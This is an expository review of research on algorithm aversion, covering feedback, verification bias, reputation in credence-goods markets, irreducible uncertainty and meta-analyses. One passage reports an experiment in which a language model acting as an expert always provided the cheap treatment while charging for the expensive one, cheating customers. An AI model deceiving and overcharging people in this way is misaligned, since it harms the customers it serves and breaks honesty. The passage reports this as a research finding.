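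A more direct test would show one group the results of 50 forecasts by a model and a person, and tell another group only that the model's average error was half the person's. Both groups would have evidence of the same advantage, so if only the second group preferred the model, seeing individual errors would explain the difference.

### When feedback helps and when it hurts

The experiments differ in what people learned and in whether they could compare the algorithm with a human.

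| Experiment | What people learned | Human alternative or adviser? | Effect on use of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | The model's results on 10 or 15 forecasts, before a single choice | Yes | Lower, even when the model had done better |
| Ahn and colleagues | The outcome after each of a series of revised predictions | No | Higher on average, but lower after advice that made a prediction worse |
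| Prahl and Van Swol | That some advice was bad | Yes | Lower, with a larger drop than for the human |
| Berger and colleagues | The adviser's past errors, with or without improvement | Yes | Lower without improvement, no drop with it |
| Leffrang and colleagues | One severe error followed by good forecasts, plus an average error | Yes | No larger initial drop than for the human, then a larger recovery |
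| Aghazadeh and colleagues | A high but imperfect accuracy rate | Yes | Higher for a decision to sell, with a weaker effect for a loan application |

Seeing how an algorithm performed tends to make people use it more when they get this feedback repeatedly, the algorithm is usually right, and they can keep adjusting how much they rely on it. People tend to use it less after seeing it make frequent errors if they then have to choose once between it and a human. These conclusions are tentative because no experiment varied all these conditions together.

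Prior expectations could explain much of the pattern. Nearly two thirds of the people in the first admissions study chose the model before seeing how it performed, and they greatly overestimated its accuracy, so its results were bound to disappoint them. People often doubt algorithms on the subject of dating, so an AI that was correct about four times in five may have pleasantly surprised them. But Ahn and colleagues did not measure what participants expected of their AI, so this explanation remains untested.

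Antoniou's model, described earlier, also implies that good evidence should weaken preconceptions in either direction. But it does not explain why people who had seen that the admissions model had the better record mostly chose the human, rather than being indifferent between the two. They may have wanted to keep control, or cared more about the chance of an excellent forecast than about the average error, since people can be more sensitive to small differences between good forecasts than between bad ones.

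If expectations drive the effect, outcome feedback alone cannot explain why people accept algorithms in some domains and reject them in others. The same feedback would make people more willing to use an algorithm if they had expected little of it, and less willing if they had expected near perfection. Researchers could test this by measuring participants' expectations and then showing everyone the same record. All of these experiments varied what people knew about an adviser's performance, but none varied whether people expected to find out if its next piece of advice was right. Researchers would therefore also need a group that knew from the start that it would never learn any outcomes.

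## What do people do when they never learn whether advice was right?

In most experiments on people working with AI, participants never learn whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 such studies, only 6 of which gave outcome feedback. Outside the laboratory, people often see an outcome only if they make one particular choice, as in the parole decisions described earlier. A doctor who orders a biopsy on a program's recommendation will find out whether the patient had cancer, but one who overrules the program and sends the patient home may never find out.

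This partial feedback can lead people to neglect a good algorithm even if they have nothing against machines.

### A doctor who sees only part of the record

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse this situation mathematically. In their model, a decision-maker, such as a doctor judging whether patients need a biopsy, supervises a machine through a long series of cases. For each patient, the doctor forms an opinion and the machine makes a recommendation, and either can be wrong. The machine is one of two types. Whenever they disagree, the doctor should follow the better type and overrule the worse one. She doesn't know which type she has, but starts with some belief about it.

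The results depend on two assumptions. The doctor always does what seems best for the current patient, so she never follows the machine just to test it. She also changes her belief about the machine only after ordering a biopsy, because otherwise she doesn't see whether its recommendation was correct. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this second assumption verification bias.

An example with invented numbers shows how the bias works. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The better machine flags 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, while the worse machine flags 60% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. If the doctor has the better machine and follows it, she sees 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. A correct alarm is 1.5 times as likely to come from the better machine as from the worse one (90% against 60%), so it multiplies the odds that she has the better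 machine by 1.5. A false alarm is a third as likely (10% against 30%), so it divides the odds by 3. One alarm of each kind therefore halves the odds:

1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5

The doctor's confidence falls even though the machine is good, because she overlooks the evidence from patients it did not flag. She orders no biopsies for these patients and so doesn't count them, although the better machine leaves 820 of every 1,000 patients unflagged and the worse one only 670.

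Once her confidence in the machine is low enough, she returns to her own judgment. She still sees what the machine recommends, and whenever she orders a biopsy for her own reasons, the result shows whether the machine was right. These cases are fair evidence, so her confidence recovers, she starts following the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if few enough patients need a biopsy, but that otherwise she eventually learns for certain that the machine is better. With the numbers above, their formula gives a threshold of about 23% of patients.

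When the machine is worse than the doctor, the danger is that she trusts it too much. If most patients need a biopsy, even a poor machine's alarms are usually correct, and a doctor who follows it never learns which patients it missed. She may become permanently convinced that it is better than she is. If few patients need a biopsy, she correctly learns to reject it.

De Véricourt and Gurkan then add mistrust to the model. A moderate, constant bias toward the doctor's own opinion doesn't change the pattern. But if she reacts strongly enough to the machine's errors, she can permanently reject a machine that is better than she is. The same overreaction also keeps her from trusting a machine that is worse. So the strong reactions to errors that Dietvorst and colleagues observed could do more lasting damage where people see only some of the outcomes.

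The doctor in this model doesn't dislike machines, but she isn't fully rational. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would learn the truth if she also drew the right conclusions from unverified cases, for example by noting how often the machine's recommendation matched her own opinion. In the example, she could also check what share of the alarms were correct, which is 50% for the better machine and 18% for the worse one. Her failure to learn therefore depends on how she uses the evidence. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether real doctors learn this way.

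### An inspector who stops too soon

In a simpler example, the outcome is worse even though the person correctly interprets every result she sees. Suppose a factory inspector is right about 69% of the items she examines. A new machine raises alarms about faulty items, and she thinks it equally likely that the alarms are right 90% or 50% of the time. If she follows an alarm, a laboratory reports whether the item was faulty, but if she ignores it and decides for herself, she gets no report.

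At first she expects an alarm to be right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. That is slightly better than her own 69%, so she follows it. Suppose the alarm turns out to be false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the 90% machine is now:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17

The chance that the next alarm will be right is therefore:

0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

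This is worse than her own record, so she stops following the machine. She then gets no more laboratory reports, so nothing changes her mind. The table shows the same calculation for other sequences.

| Results of the alarms she followed | Probability that she has the 90% machine | Chance that the next alarm is right | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 70% | Follows |
| Wrong | 17% | 57% | Stops for good |
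| Right, wrong | 26% | 61% | Stops for good |
| Right, right, wrong | 39% | 66% | Stops for good |
| Right, right, right, wrong | 54% | 72% | Follows |

She stops using the machine if any of its first three alarms is wrong. Even a machine that is right 90% of the time has a 72.9% chance (0.9³) of getting all three right, so she abandons it at least 27.1% of the time. Later errors that come close together can also make her stop, which raises the total to about 33%.

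If she has the 50% machine, she keeps seeing its errors until she gives it up, but if she gives up a good machine, she never discovers her mistake. This is the "hot stove" effect described earlier. If half of all machines were good and many inspectors behaved this way, about a quarter of the abandoned machines would be good.

An observer who knew the algorithm's true accuracy would see an inspector ignoring advice that is right 90% of the time and relying on her own judgment, which is right 69% of the time. Her behaviour meets the definition of algorithm aversion, even though she started out slightly in favour of the algorithm and followed the evidence.

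However, she is rational only in the short term. Suppose her first alarm was false and she expects 100 more. If she followed the next ten as a test, she would make about 1.2 fewer correct decisions on average. But there is a one in six chance that the machine is good, and it would then make about 19 more correct decisions than she would over the remaining 90 alarms. That chance adds about 3 correct decisions on average, which is more than the test loses, so an inspector who thinks ahead would run it. But an inspector whose employer blames her for each mistake may not want to, and a doctor may think it wrong to test a machine on patients.

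She could also learn from the alarms she ignores. If her errors and the machine's are unrelated, she will agree about 65% of the time with a machine that is 90% accurate, and half the time with one that is 50% accurate. After a few hundred alarms, the difference would be fairly clear.

If the alarms came from a colleague about whom the inspector had the same initial beliefs, she would abandon the colleague as often as she would abandon the algorithm. Partial feedback therefore makes people rely less on algorithms than on humans only if something else differs between the two. For example, a colleague might explain a mistake, or other people might vouch for the colleague. A small difference in initial beliefs would also be enough. If the inspector were 60% sure that the colleague was a good judge, an error on the third alarm would no longer make her stop, and the chance of abandoning a good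 colleague within three alarms would fall from 27% to 19%.

### Skilled experts who avoid a decision aid

Experts may also avoid algorithms because of what their customers cannot see. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) examines this possibility in markets for credence goods, such as medical care and repairs.

In their first experiment, 300 people played in groups of three experts and three customers for 25 rounds. Each customer had a big or a small problem. An expensive treatment solved both kinds, and a cheap one solved only small problems. Customers found out whether their problem was solved, but those who received the expensive treatment couldn't tell whether they had needed it. One expert in each group made the right diagnosis 75% of the time and the other two 50% of the time, and customers did not know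 which expert was more accurate.

After ten rounds, experts could pay to raise their accuracy to 90%, which also raised their prices by the same amount. Experts who paid improved their own skill in half of the groups and rented an algorithmic aid, which they could ignore, in the other half. Customers could see who had paid.

Experts paid for the improvement 64% of the time, whether it was a personal skill or an algorithm. More and less able experts bought the skill about equally often, but less able experts rented the algorithm 73% of the time and more able experts only 45%. Erlei and Meub think more able experts turned down the algorithm to show customers that they didn't need it.

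A second experiment with 312 people tested this explanation by varying whether experts had a future reputation to protect. With 15 rounds left, 52% of the more able experts and 90% of the less able rented the aid as soon as it appeared. With one round left, 67% and 79% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap came almost entirely from more able experts who thought customers would take renting as a sign of low ability. None of these experts rented the aid at first when 15 rounds were left, compared with half when one round was left.

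Most experts did not share this fear, and most customers' views did not support it. When 15 rounds remained, about half of the customers thought that an expert who rented the aid was more likely to be skilled, and about a third thought the opposite. Still, the experiment shows that people can avoid an algorithm without doubting its accuracy or disliking it, because they care how using it looks to customers who can't assess their work.

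The skilled experts' choice to avoid the aid wasn't clearly a mistake, either. In the first experiment, if an expert was honest and customers knew the expert was skilled, their expected income would have been the same with or without the aid, because the higher price cancelled out the benefit of better diagnoses. The inspector's avoidance was different, because using a good machine would have led to far fewer errors.

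The customers reacted mainly to what they could see. They were between 21 and 38 percentage points more likely to switch experts after one left their problem unsolved, but only about 5 points more likely after an unnecessary expensive treatment. The unsolved problem also cost them more (150 coins in lost income, compared with at most 60 for the unnecessary treatment), so visibility may explain only part of the difference. Customers still visited an expert at least 95% of the time, even though they could not judge the experts.

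These experiments varied the type of improvement and whether customers could use past results in later rounds. They didn't vary how well customers could check a particular treatment, and they measured experts' use of an algorithm instead of customers' reliance on one.

### Human experts and language-model experts

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) compared how willing customers were to approach human and AI experts in a similar market. Four experts competed for four customers in a single round, so nobody could build a reputation. The experts always knew the right diagnosis, so customers only had to worry about whether the experts were honest. Customers saw the prices and either chose an expert or left the market with a small guaranteed payment.

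About 300 customers faced human experts and about 600 faced experts played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024. The model was instructed to maximise the earnings of the person it represented. Some versions also received data from earlier markets between humans or between AI systems.

Every customer played under three sets of rules. Under the first, experts could provide either treatment and charge for either. Under the second, customers could see which treatment they had received, so experts had to charge the matching price. Under the third, experts were liable, so they had to solve the problem but could still overcharge. The table shows how many customers approached an expert and what share of the maximum total income each market achieved.

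| Rules | Approached a human | Approached the language model | Efficiency with humans | Efficiency with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66% | 44% to 50% | 61% | 37% to 38% |
| Visible treatment | 66% | Lower, except 67% for the version given human data | 65% | 39% to 43% |
| Liability | 78% | 77% to 78% | 84% | 83% to 84% |

Without protection, customers were 16 to 22 percentage points less likely to approach the language model than a human. Liability eliminated this gap by protecting customers from the worst outcome, without making anything easier to check. Making the treatment visible came closest to improving checkability, but it did not make customers more willing to approach human experts, and in two of the three versions it did not close the gap between humans and the model. It told customers only a limited amount, because someone who sees that they received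 the expensive treatment still can't tell whether they needed it.

Customers had good reason to avoid the language model. When they had no protection, it always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, so every customer who had a big problem ended up worse off. Most human experts treated all their customers honestly, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one. The customers' caution therefore wasn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The human experts and the model also set different prices, so the label alone can't explain the gap.

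Erlei also ran simulated markets in which language models played both the experts and the customers. None of the customers approached an expert without liability, but all of them did with it. The experts' prices were mostly so high that a customer who expected to be cheated would do better to leave. Customers can evidently abandon a market for machine advice because of what they expect to happen in it, even when human discomfort with machines plays no part.

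### When customers know what the AI is trying to do

In a further experiment, human experts could let the language model set prices and choose treatments on their behalf. In one version, the model's objective was always to maximise the expert's earnings. In another, experts could choose the objective, for example to maximise the combined earnings of expert and customer or to treat both fairly. Some of the 610 customers learned the objective and others did not.

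When experts could choose the model's objective and there was no protection, telling customers the objective raised the share who approached an expert from 66% to 80%. The share of experts who chose a model that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%, and the share who chose a selfish model fell from 53% to 11%. The market achieved 74% of its highest possible income, compared with about 52% when the objectives were secret and 61% in the earlier market with only human experts. But when the model was always selfish, telling customers so reduced the share who approached an expert from 70% to 56%.

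These results qualify the argument that people who can't check outcomes trust humans more than formulas because a formula has no intentions to assess. People can assess an AI's instructions in a similar way, and customers responded strongly to them. Disclosing the instructions made the adviser's aims easier to judge, but customers still could not check the diagnosis.

Disclosure may be less effective outside an experiment. The researchers guaranteed that what the customers read was true, whereas a bank's customers would have to take the bank's word for what its AI was designed to maximise. The experts also did not know that customers might see their choice. A company that did know would have a reason to advertise a generous objective whether or not its AI followed it.

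### What records of overridden advice can show

Hospitals and businesses can count how often their staff override an algorithm, but a high rate is not a reliable measure of distrust. The staff may dislike machines, may have seen a few early errors and never had the chance to change their minds, or may worry about looking incompetent. They may also be right to override a poor algorithm.

The records can also mislead anyone who uses them to judge the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose the inspector now follows an alarm only when she agrees with it, and that her errors and the machine's are unrelated. A machine whose alarms are right 90% of the time will appear to be right about 95% of the time, because the laboratory tests only the items that both judged faulty. The alarms she ignores would have been right about 80% of the time, but this is not recorded. A machine that is right only half of the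 time would appear to be right 69% of the time, the same as the inspector.

Some patterns could still help separate the explanations. If learning from partial feedback is responsible, people whose first few experiences with an algorithm happened to be good should use it more for a long time, even if everyone has the same algorithm. If distaste is responsible, early luck should matter less. Concern about reputation should matter most where clients can see an expert using the algorithm.

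Researchers could test more cleanly whether partial feedback is the problem by giving everyone the same advice, then showing one group every outcome and another group only the outcomes of advice they followed. If it is, the first group should come to use a good algorithm more than the second. Half of each group would need to believe the advice came from a person, so that the experiment also compared algorithms with human advisers.

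## Do people reject algorithms because outcomes are unpredictable?

People also avoid good algorithms where every result becomes known, so hidden outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, attribute this avoidance to irreducible uncertainty. Chance plays a large part in investing and medicine, so even the best possible algorithm will often be wrong, and people who want a nearly perfect answer look for it elsewhere. If this is right, unpredictable outcomes cause some of the resistance that seems to come from poor checkability.

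### Choosing a forecaster when chance matters

Dietvorst and Bharti ran nine studies with 4,820 people. In some, participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, on tasks that differed in how much chance affected the outcome. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, some outcomes were set by an equation and others were random. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst and Bharti worked. More randomness made a perfect forecast less likely for the algorithm and for everyone else.

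Participants nevertheless became more likely to choose their own forecasts as the noise increased. Even those who recognised that the algorithm did better on average did this, because they cared more about getting a perfect forecast and thought their own were more likely to be perfect. That belief is hard to defend, because if chance raises outcomes as often as it lowers them, and small changes are more common than large ones, the forecast with the smallest average error is also the most likely to be exactly right.

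The researchers varied the irreducible uncertainty in the tasks, but they could score every forecast exactly at every level. People used the best algorithm less as uncertainty rose, even though the outcomes remained equally checkable.

People may have preferred human forecasts partly because they tend to favor their own opinions. But Dietvorst and Bharti also asked people to choose between two models with the same average performance. Participants preferred the model with the better chance of a perfect or nearly perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off. They would also pay more to upgrade to such a model than to others with the same expected earnings.

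### How a larger average error can seem smaller

Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a person is equally likely to miss by 0 or 9. The table shows the average penalty for each under three assumptions about how the penalty grows with the size of the error.

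| How people feel an error | Algorithm | Person | Who seems better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 4 | (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5 | The algorithm |
| As its square | 16 | (0 + 81) / 2 = 40.5 | The algorithm |
| As its square root | 2 | (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5 | The person |

The square root is only an example, and a milder curve would also reverse the ranking. If people feel an error as its size raised to some power, the person seems better whenever that power is below about 0.85.

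The same curve explains why noise matters. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is 2 units closer to the truth than the person's. If the algorithm is exactly right and the person misses by 2, the square roots of their errors differ by about 1.4. If chance has pushed their errors up to 10 and 12, the square roots differ by only about 0.3, so the same 2-unit advantage feels about a fifth as large.

Statisticians, by contrast, usually penalise squared errors, which gives large misses extra weight. A forecasting model built this way may avoid a few big errors by making many small ones, and so give fewer of the exact answers its users want. Better technology would reduce only the errors that come from poor forecasting. Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that waiting for algorithms to improve will not be enough to win acceptance in domains where the remaining errors come from chance.

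### Always off by one, or sometimes exactly right

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) tested this idea further in 16 studies. In one, people read a description of 35 flowers, each with five petals, any of which could be spotted. The most common number of spotted petals was 5, the median was 4 and the mean was 3.2. Three models each predicted a different one of these numbers for the next flower. Predicting 4 would miss by the least on average, but 61% of the 250 participants chose the model that predicted 5, while 26% chose 4 and 13% chose 3.2.

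The clearest evidence on algorithms comes from another experiment, in which about 500 people predicted the output of a "number machine." The machine combined three inputs by a fixed formula and then randomly added or subtracted 1. In each of 20 practice rounds, people made a prediction and then saw a statistical model's prediction and the right answer. Finally, they chose whether their bonus would depend on their own prediction or the model's. The bonus was $1, minus 10 cents for each unit of error.

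For half the participants, the model ignored the random part and so always missed by 1. For the others, it guessed the random part and was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both versions had an average error of 1 and an expected bonus of 90 cents. Participants missed by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model.

The model that always missed by 1 was used by 36% of people, while 51% used the one that was sometimes exactly right. The pattern of the model's errors caused this 15-point difference. Checkability and unpredictability can't explain it, because everyone had the same feedback and the machine was equally noisy for both groups. But about half of the participants still rejected a much better forecaster that was often perfect, so diminishing sensitivity was probably not their only reason.

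Two of Dietvorst's other experiments help show how far the preference for exact answers goes. In one, 87% of 502 people preferred a model that was perfect in six rounds out of nine to a model built to minimise squared error, although the bonus rules favoured the second model by about 6 cents on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the popular model also had the smaller average error (about 2.3 compared with 3.2), so anyone who only wanted to minimise average error would have chosen it too. In the other, 92% of 504 people preferred a model that always missed by 1 to a model that was perfect in two rounds out of ten and missed by 4 or 8 in the rest, so most people evidently care about more than the number of perfect answers.

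Diminishing sensitivity applies to any forecaster. It should lead people to prefer an erratic algorithm to a steady human, and it should turn them against algorithms only when they expect the algorithm to be steadier. Dietvorst thinks people usually expect this. He told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are a little worse on average, "but they could do anything".

### Does it meet the target, or beat the alternative?

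Dietvorst has also proposed that people ask whether an algorithm will meet their performance goal, when they should ask whether it will beat human judgment. *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016) describes people as using their current forecasting method by default and then deciding whether to switch. In a study described by Chicago Booth, participants who had learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better.

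For example, a manager may want forecasts within 5% of actual demand. If the algorithm achieves this 30% of the time and the manager 20%, the algorithm is the better choice. But if she decides that 30% isn't good enough, she will reject it without asking whether her own forecasts meet the same standard. Noise makes any fixed target harder to reach, so this explanation also predicts that people will reject algorithms more often in unpredictable domains. It also fits the number-machine experiment, because a model that always misses by 1 never meets a target of being exactly right.

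The two explanations lead to different predictions when people already use an algorithm. Diminishing sensitivity would still lead them to switch to a human who seemed more likely to be perfect. If people instead hold only new methods to a target, they should keep an imperfect algorithm and reject a human who falls short of the target.

Targets can also explain some choices that diminishing sensitivity cannot. A diagnosis of whether a patient has a disease is either right or wrong, so there are no near misses. A formula that is right 60% of the time has a smaller average penalty than a clinician who is right 50% of the time, whatever the shape of the curve. Someone might still reject the formula because 60% falls short of their target.

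*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a representative survey about decisions of this kind, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in how many errors people would accept from algorithms, and no link between accepting errors and willingness to take risks. But the survey concerned how often an algorithm may be wrong, while Dietvorst's experiments concerned the size of its errors. Respondents did accept fewer errors from algorithms than from human experts in at least some domains, such as rejecting suitable job applicants, which fits the idea that people set a stricter target for algorithms.

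### Uncertain but checkable, settled but uncheckable

Irreducible uncertainty is separate from checkability, so a task can have both, only one, or neither. For example, the price a medieval farmer paid for a horse was settled centuries ago, but nobody can check it if no record survives.

| | People can find out the answer | Nobody can find out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance plays little or no part | A sum | The price of the farmer's horse |
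| Chance plays a large part | The next card in blackjack | Whether a prisoner who stayed in jail would have reoffended |

People should accept algorithms more readily for blackjack than for the horse if acceptance depends on checkability, but less readily if it depends on predictability. Both explanations predict more acceptance for sums than for the prisoner's case, so comparing those two cases cannot show which explanation is right.

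Dietvorst uses blackjack as an example in a talk for Chicago Booth. Players in Las Vegas can buy a card that gives the best move in every situation, but players who follow it still lose about as many hands as they win. He says that people quickly abandon the card, although they see each result almost at once. But they happily use calculators, which are essentially always right, and weather forecasts, which are often very close. People can check the results of all three, so checkability cannot explain why they treat blackjack differently.

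These are illustrations, not experimental results. The survey paper also cites research in which people did choose algorithms for decisions under risk, which in its classification include dice and card games. Dietvorst's *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025) limits the role of unpredictability too. In its framework, laypeople judge an algorithm by how often they expect it to be nearly perfect, whereas experts look at its average error. Unpredictability matters most once people have seen the algorithm make errors. Before that, they rely on their beliefs about what algorithms can do.

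Unpredictability is also different from difficulty. Bogert and colleagues found that people relied more on an algorithm when counting larger crowds. A large crowd is hard for a person to count, but the number of people in it isn't random, and an algorithm could in principle count them perfectly.

The evidence on noise covers only questions whose answers people can find out. It shows that checkability is not enough to make people accept a good algorithm, but not whether they would resist one on a question like the price of the horse. The closest evidence is Logg and colleagues' romantic attraction task, in which people favoured the algorithm although there was probably no true answer.

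### Does noise make skill harder to check?

A defender of the checkability hypothesis could reply that unpredictability does lower checkability, because noise makes it harder to tell from a few cases whether an adviser is any good.

The effect can be very large. Suppose an algorithm makes the best possible forecast of each day's sales, while a manager's forecasts stray from it with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance) of 2 units. Chance moves the actual sales away from the best forecast with a standard deviation of *s* units. If both kinds of deviation follow bell curves and are unrelated, then, with the angle in radians:

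chance that the manager's forecast is closer on a given day = arctan(*s*) / π

The manager comes closer on 25% of days when *s* is 1 and on about 47% when *s* is 10. After 9 days in the quieter market, someone who only counts which forecaster came closer more often would pick the wrong one about 5% of the time. In the noisier market, it would take about 670 days for the error rate to fall that low.

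A choice that was the best one available can look wrong in hindsight. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues suggest in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that this may be why managers hesitate to use AI when uncertainty is high.

The reply is right about skill, but checkability has so far meant being able to find out whether a particular output was correct. Despite the noise, the manager still learns exactly how many units the shop sold and how far off each forecast was. Noise makes it harder to tell from those results which forecaster is better.

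Even if "checkable" also covers skill, the experiments cannot be fully explained by people having trouble seeing which forecaster is more skilled. Some of Dietvorst and Bharti's participants knew that the algorithm was better on average and still chose their own judgment. In the number-machine experiment, the noise was the same in both groups, and nearly everyone had seen the model do better overall across 20 rounds. Their use of the model still depended on how its errors were distributed.

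Noisy outcomes also make a human's lack of skill as hard to see as an algorithm's strength. Noise alone gives people no reason to favour the human, so they would have to rely on what they already believed about each.

Workers could reject an algorithm to look skilled. In the mathematical model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a worker overrides an algorithm for this reason even when his own information is less accurate. Highly skilled workers always report their own view, so less skilled workers can imitate them by doing the same. As the algorithm becomes more uncertain, overriding it reduces accuracy less and becomes a more convincing signal of skill, so workers do it more. This would happen even if every unit of error mattered equally to them. Reputation is unlikely to explain the number-machine results, because those participants were choosing for their own bonus and had no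 employer to impress.

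## Do capability, personal fit and moral stakes explain the pattern better?

People tend to prefer an AI's sales forecasts to a person's, even though sales depend partly on chance, so unpredictability does not fully explain where people accept algorithms. Several other explanations involve neither chance nor checking. People may use algorithms for the tasks they think algorithms do well. They may also want a human when they hope for personal treatment, when the decision is moral, when a mistake would be serious, or when they would otherwise lose control. Three recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, bear on these explanations. None measured checkability, but researchers could use their data to test whether it helps explain the pattern.

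### Where people prefer AI

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated 93 decision contexts, such as diagnosing cancer, on how capable AI seemed and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. The average preference for AI was d = 0.27 in those contexts and −0.50 in the rest.

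The measure d, known as Cohen's d, expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / standard deviation of responses

A positive d means that people preferred AI. Suppose people rate their willingness to use an adviser from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A d of 0.20 would mean that AI scored 0.3 points higher than a human, and a d of −0.70 would mean that it scored about one point lower.

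In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues divided the data at the median ratings, so that "high" means only higher than usual.

| How capable AI seems | Need for personal treatment | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

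The prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in 80% of similar studies. All four intervals include zero, so the two ratings predict averages much better than what people will do in a particular study. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 28% of studies in the most favourable group should show a preference for humans, and about 22% of those in the least favourable group should show a preference for AI. Other influences, possibly including checkability, could explain much of this remaining variation.

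The need for personal treatment seems to matter only where AI seems capable. Where AI did not seem capable, people were, if anything, less averse to it on tasks that called for personal treatment (−0.40) than on tasks that did not (−0.70). A few extreme results may partly explain that difference, because the three negative averages lay between −0.36 and −0.47 when eight outliers were excluded.

Some of the tasks that illustrate these findings fit the checkability hypothesis badly. The preferences in the next table come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, except the one for fraud, which comes from MIT. The entries about checking are rough judgments.

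| Task | Whom people tend to prefer | Is there a true answer? | Does the user usually learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a product's sales | AI | Yes, once the period ends | Yes |
| Estimating when an artist painted a picture | AI | Yes | Rarely |
| Detecting fraud | AI | Yes | Only in cases that someone investigates |
| Diagnosing skin cancer | Human | Yes | Often, if a biopsy follows |
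| Recommending a film | Human | Yes, for a given viewer | Yes, within hours |

If outcome feedback explained the pattern, people should accept AI more readily for films than for paintings. Demonstrability fits the pattern a little better, because an expert may be able to show other people when an artist painted a picture, but nobody can prove to a bored viewer that a film was a good choice. When a task calls for personal treatment, the right answer often differs from person to person, so ratings of personalisation may partly measure how hard an answer is to demonstrate. Skin cancer doesn't fit this idea, because a laboratory can demonstrate the diagnosis.

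Perceived capability is also very close to the preference it is meant to explain. Anyone who thinks AI does a job better than people has a reason to choose it, but that doesn't explain why AI seems better at some jobs than others. Checkability could be part of the answer, since people can learn how well AI performs only where someone can score the results. The ratings also came from coders, not participants. Some of the studies date from around 2000, when participants may have thought much less of a computer's abilities than a coder would now.

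### Analytical tasks and emotional tasks

Castelo and colleagues argued that people trust algorithms with objective tasks because they think machines are good at logic and bad at emotion. Qin and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking 13 coders to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each of the 93 contexts involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotions. Neither rating identified a group of tasks for which people reliably preferred AI.

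The results for logical reasoning even point slightly in the wrong direction. Among tasks with little need for personal treatment, the average was −0.20 for highly analytical tasks and 0.08 for less analytical ones, although chance could easily explain the gap. Emotional tasks seemed to put people off AI only when the researchers considered how analytical and emotional a task was without accounting for how capable AI seemed. The averages for less and more emotional tasks were 0.07 and 0.18 where AI seemed capable, and −0.53 and −0.50 where it did not. People may therefore resist AI on emotional tasks mainly because they think it does them badly.

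This counts against the objectivity account, but 131 of the 150 samples fell on the analytical side, so there were few intuitive tasks for comparison.

It is much weaker evidence against checkability, because how people reach an answer differs from how they find out whether it was right. If people strongly preferred AI on every task with quick feedback, and such tasks were equally common among analytical and emotional ones, the coders' ratings would predict nothing even though checkability would explain a great deal. Qin and colleagues also tested 13 other possible influences, including the country's unemployment rate and whether the AI was a robot, but not checkability or feedback.

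Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), coded objectivity directly. It combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of d = −0.21. The average was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, according to the published results file, *Descriptive Statistics*. This difference could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with an advantage of about 0.2 for objective tasks.

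### Differences between domains, methods and years

In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people resisted AI least in business operations and management (−0.12) and much more in law and public safety (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40). This ordering partly fits checkability, because a company can count its sales, while a court never learns what a prisoner would have done if released. Other domains fit less well. Investing and finance, where prices are public every day, averaged −0.26, compared with −0.19 for healthcare and −0.18 for entertainment and lifestyle. Transport had the worst average, −0.80, although a passenger knows at once whether a car has arrived safely. However, only seven results concerned transport, and people may also resist AI there because a crash can kill.

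The skill of the human alternative mattered more than objectivity. The average was −0.27 when studies compared AI with human experts and almost exactly zero when they compared it with non-experts. It was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better. Preferring a better human is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Nearly two thirds of the results came with no information about relative performance, so an average across all the results mixes mistakes with sensible choices.

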